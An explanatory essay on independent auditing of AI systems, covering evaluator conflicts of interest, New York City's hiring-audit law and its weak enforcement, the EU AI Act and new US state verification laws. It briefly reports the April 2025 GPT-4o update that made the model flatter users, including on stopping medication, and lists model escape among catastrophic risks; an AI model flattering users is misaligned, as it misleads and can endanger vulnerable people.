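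Brundage and colleagues propose limiting conflicts of interest by requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they assess. They also propose standard terms of engagement, so that a company could not shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between companies and auditors in either direction. The paper calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Its contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who know auditing well but would also benefit from more demand for it.

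AEF-1 is a 2025 standard for judging a single evaluation, written by Conrad Stosz of Transluce and others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its minimum conditions. Evaluators must be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and should ideally see its internal workings. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must also control the scope and methods of their work and how they present the results.

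In that summary, AEF-1 guards against the developer's influence by giving evaluators control over their own work, while Brundage and colleagues also try to regulate the relationship between evaluator and developer. These protections address different risks. An evaluator may soften its report to win the next contract even if it is completely free to write what it wants, and it may be unable to report what an employee told it even if it has no financial ties to the developer.

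The OpenAI pilots have mixed results against AEF-1's conditions. METR sets its own priorities, but only within a training run that it and OpenAI have agreed on. Apollo Research writes its own conclusions but needs confirmation of some of the facts behind them.

Adan and colleagues found a more general version of this problem in 12 African AI evaluation projects. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computers, funding and model access they depended on were at most partly independent. An embedded evaluator is in the same position, however well it negotiates, until someone other than the company guarantees its access. Some new laws on outside verification aim to provide that guarantee.

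### Ordinary product features

Almost none of this work covers features like the email assistant. OpenAI's first embedded assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and METR's reviews of Anthropic focus on catastrophic risks. These priorities are sensible for so few evaluators, but they don't include errors such as a summary that drops the "not" from a clinic's message. Accenture's work may come closer to everyday use because the company has experience with how businesses use AI.

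Brundage and colleagues would include some of these harms. One of their four risk categories covers social effects such as addiction to AI and AI helping people harm themselves. They want audits to take account of changes between major releases, and they propose periodic deep reviews, extra reviews after serious incidents or large changes, and continuous automated checks of how a product behaves.

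The automated checks would be the easiest part to extend to small updates. With an ordinary account and a high enough usage limit, an outside group could send the same few thousand conversations to ChatGPT every day and compare the answers. Such a group could have found within hours that the April 2025 update had made GPT-4o more flattering, but only if it had thought to include conversations about stopping medication or hearing voices, which OpenAI's own testers had not thought to do.

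## Laws that require an outside audit, from New York City's hiring rule to the laws of 2026

METR can work at Anthropic only while Anthropic agrees to it, and a company that doesn't want an evaluator doesn't have to invite one. A law can require an outside audit whether or not the company wants it. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's law has been in force long enough for researchers to study how employers responded.

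### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers software that scores, ranks or classifies job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also notify applicants who live in the city.

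Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), auditors are not independent if they helped to build, sell or use the tool, if they work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or if they have a financial interest in either. The employer or the vendor hires the auditor, so the audit fee evidently does not count as a financial interest. The city keeps no list of approved auditors and sets no competence test. Auditors are in practice contracted evaluators, and lenient ones may win more clients.

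The auditor mostly works from records of how the tool treated past applicants and the sex and race those applicants gave. An employer may rely on records pooled from several employers if it contributed its own or has never used the tool. If there are too few records, the auditor may use test data, for which the city has set no standards. Most employers rent their tools, so neither they nor their auditors can usually examine the vendor's code or training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on AI auditing, points out that the rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

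### The impact ratio

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a simple example:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.80 |

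Under the four-fifths rule, a longstanding rule of thumb, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice harms a group, though it does not prove illegal discrimination. Auditors must calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. They do not have to examine age or disability.

Many applicants do not give their sex or race, and the calculation leaves them out. If 50 more women had applied in the example without stating their sex, and the tool had rejected them all, the women's selection rate would have been 40 out of 150, and the ratio would have fallen to 0.53. If the tool had selected all 50, the ratio would have been 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues used this kind of extreme assumption to test published audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.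 The figure was 28% under the milder assumption that the missing applicants resembled the others.

Pooling employers' data can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose one company selects 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women, while another selects 50 of 100 men but only 20 of 100 women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.4 at the second company but 0.94 in the pooled data, and both companies are allowed to publish the pooled ratio.

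For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. But an employer may interview only the top scorers. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and half of each group score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. The top 100 could still be 80 men and 20 women, and an employer who interviewed only those 100 would select men at four times the rate of women.

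Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio and requires no action on a bad result. One of the city's sample audits shows a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though it might be breaking other laws against discrimination.

### What employers published

For a study by Wright and colleagues, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. Each student spent up to half an hour per employer, as a determined job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). Eleven employers had published both. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the city had been enforcing the law for only about four months.

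Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But in a companion study, people who worked for audit firms said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fell below that level. Several firms also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

Those clients may have been following sensible legal advice. A low ratio on a company's website could help a rejected applicant sue. Fines under Local Law 144 are at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer with bad audit results therefore has a reason not to publish them, even though the law requires it, so the published results are probably better than average.

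Gerchick, of the American Civil Liberties Union, and her colleagues later gathered every public audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because an audit contains many ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to count toward the 53%.

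The quality of the audits varied widely. In 83% of them, some applicants' sex or race was missing. A few relied on test data that could not have revealed bias. In one of these, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which will tend to show equal treatment however the real tool behaves. One audit firm gave its clients' tools a "pass" on various standards even where most applicants' demographic data was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a client's tool.

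### Why a missing audit is not proof of a breach

Local Law 144 applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a conclusion that people reached in another way. The law covers an employer that gives the tool's score a weight of 40% and each of two interviews 30%, but not one that uses the same tool and weights all three equally. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders cannot see the weights.

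An employer with no audit on its website may therefore be obeying the law, because it uses no such tool or uses one in a way the law does not cover. It may instead have hidden a bad audit or never have heard of the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that the absence of an audit cannot show whether the employer has complied. The 18 published audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers had been using covered tools, but only 9% if 200 had. The researchers could not find out which was closer. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

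The city required an audit but let each employer decide whether it needed one. Meta's questionnaire is similar, because the product team's answers help decide whether a person reviews its launch. Lawmakers could have avoided much of the problem by requiring every employer that uses hiring software to register it and explain in writing why it does or doesn't need an audit. An inspector could then check a sample of the explanations.

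### The state's audit of the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly in response to complaints. Rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them, let alone how much weight the score had, which makes it hard for them to complain.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential problems.

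The 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits.) Some may turn out to be lawful. But a gap of 17 to one suggests that the department had barely looked for violations, and according to the Comptroller it had not consulted the city's own technology office about possible ones.

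All 32 companies had already published an audit, because the department took their names from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The review could not identify employers that had failed to publish a required audit. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations without first receiving complaints or to study why it received so few. It will probably review published audits better in future, but employers that publish nothing still face little risk of enforcement.

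### Hiring tools under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes hiring software as high-risk but lets its developer do the assessment. Article 43 divides high-risk systems into three groups:

| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring, border control and most other listed uses | The developer |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The developer if it fully applies official EU standards, otherwise an outside body |
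| AI in products such as medical devices and machinery | Whoever must assess the product under existing safety law, often an outside body |

A developer that assesses itself checks its quality management and technical documents against the Act's requirements and signs a declaration that the system complies. A national authority must approve the outside bodies, but a company usually chooses and pays the one it uses. EU lawmakers said they were limiting the outside bodies' role in a first phase because professional certifiers had more experience with product safety than with other AI risks.

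An amendment has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

If a company sells the same CV-ranking program in New York and Paris, an outside auditor calculates one kind of statistic for New York, while the company itself will have to assess much more for Paris, including accuracy, the quality of its training data and whether people can oversee the system. The European assessment is more likely to cover a fault such as misreading foreign qualifications, but the company carrying it out has an interest in selling the program.

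### Illinois, California and Connecticut

US states have mostly relied on developers to assess and disclose their own risks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) puts the frontier AI laws of California and New York in this group, along with parts of the EU's Act. In 2026 several states began to write outside testers into law:

| Law | Who must have an outside check | What the law sets up |
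|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Audits of compliance with the act |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | State designation of verification organisations |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody | A pilot with up to five approved organisations |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed in Congress) | Very large frontier developers, every six months | Federal licences for verification organisations |

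Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires an audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, which New York City's law does not require. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted report and send it to the state. The penalty for failing to get an audit is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Even the higher penalty is less than 1% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

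The developer still hires its own auditor. The auditor must be "financially independent" of frontier companies, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues' *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). That presumably rules out an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but an auditor without shares may still hope to be hired again next year.

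Illinois auditors will check whether a developer has obeyed the act and has adequate internal controls. The act requires the developer to write and follow a safety framework, but the developer sets the framework's danger thresholds. An auditor could truthfully report full compliance by a company whose thresholds were far too high, just as outside certifiers approved chemical plants' management systems without requiring lower emissions. Publishing the framework reduces this problem a little, because other experts can read and criticise it.

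The framework also covers only catastrophic risks. These are risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and that involves a weapon of mass destruction, an autonomous crime or cyberattack, or a model that escapes control. The framework would not have covered the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

California addresses an earlier problem, that customers can't easily tell a competent evaluator from a bad one. Kalkar and colleagues explain that under SB 813, an organisation can earn a state designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. These laws may help create a supply of good evaluators before any law requires companies to use them, but companies that expect a bad result can choose not to be evaluated.

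Connecticut encourages companies to take part by letting those whose systems pass use the verification as supporting evidence if someone sues them. This could attract companies that would otherwise avoid outside review, but it also gives them more reason to prefer a lenient verifier. How well the incentive works depends heavily on whether the state checks the verifiers' work.

### Which uses need an outsider

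Kalkar and colleagues argue that whether an AI tool needs an outside evaluation depends on its use, so a model that screens job applicants may require one while the same model drafting emails does not. Lawmakers would set the criteria, including how severe and reversible the harm could be, how many vulnerable people it could affect, whether they could contest a decision, and whether an existing regulator already checks the system. For other uses, a developer's own testing may be enough.

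The main argument for requiring outside audits only for high-risk features is that qualified evaluators are scarce. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI features, of which 50 are high-risk, and a fifth of those 50 would cause serious harm, compared with 2% of the rest. Auditing all 50 would cover ten harmful features, while auditing 50 of the others at random would cover one on average. Using evaluators' limited time to audit features such as email drafting would therefore be wasteful.

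But the other 950 features include 19 harmful ones, so makers alone would test about two-thirds of all harmful features. Someone also has to assign each feature to a class, and a feature's name can be misleading. An email assistant sounds harmless, but it could cause harm by dropping the word "not" when it summarises a clinic's message. New York's experience suggests that companies should not classify their own features alone.

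The objection is strong, but it supports adding cheap checks to low-risk features rather than auditing them all. A regulator could check a small random sample of these features each year, as Meta could with its low-risk launches, and order a full evaluation after a serious incident.

Kalkar and colleagues make a different objection, that the new laws' focus on frontier developers and catastrophes will train evaluators to answer developers' questions and leave hospitals, schools and employers without evidence about the tools they use. Their organisations work on AI evaluation and would gain from wider demand for it, but the GPT-4o update and the hiring audits support their point that ordinary uses of AI can do harm far below the catastrophic threshold.

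### Taking the payment out of the company's hands

Independence rules like New York's bar auditors from owning shares in or working for the company they audit, but still let the company hire the auditor. Kalkar and colleagues instead propose a compulsory fund, much like the central pool in the Gujarat experiment. Companies would pay sliding-scale fees in advance. A public or non-profit body would decide which evaluators were qualified, and a separately governed administrator would choose and pay the evaluator for each job. Neither companies nor evaluators would help run the fund.

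Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating evaluations, retesting products after a fix and responding to incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto this work, so the reserve could fund the backchecks that most audit systems lack. Evaluators could not sell advice to the companies they assessed. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access. An evaluator who did not get enough information could report that the evidence was insufficient, so a company would gain little by withholding records.

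Each precedent they cite supports only part of the plan. Companies listed on US stock markets pay compulsory fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms, but they still choose and pay their own auditors. Drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992 and cannot pick their reviewer, which is closer to the proposal. But the reviewers examine trials that the companies themselves ran. Meta cannot take back the $130 million it put into an irrevocable trust for the board that hears appeals against its content decisions, but the board will need more from Meta when that money runs out.

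A single administrator could also make bad choices. If it assigned an evaluator who knew nothing about medicine to a medical chatbot, the developer could not hire a better one. The administrator might also face political pressure over which companies to examine most closely. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a public body approve the budget and an outside accountant check the fund every year. These checks would do more to protect the money than to ensure that evaluators are chosen well. Publishing the reasons for each assignment would help with the choice of evaluators, as would letting a company object to an unqualified evaluator without naming a replacement.

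A fund could also pay for tests that no company has a reason to commission. An administrator with a small budget for testing ordinary features could pick an email assistant at random, have a nurse and a Tamil speaker test it for a week, and publish what they found.
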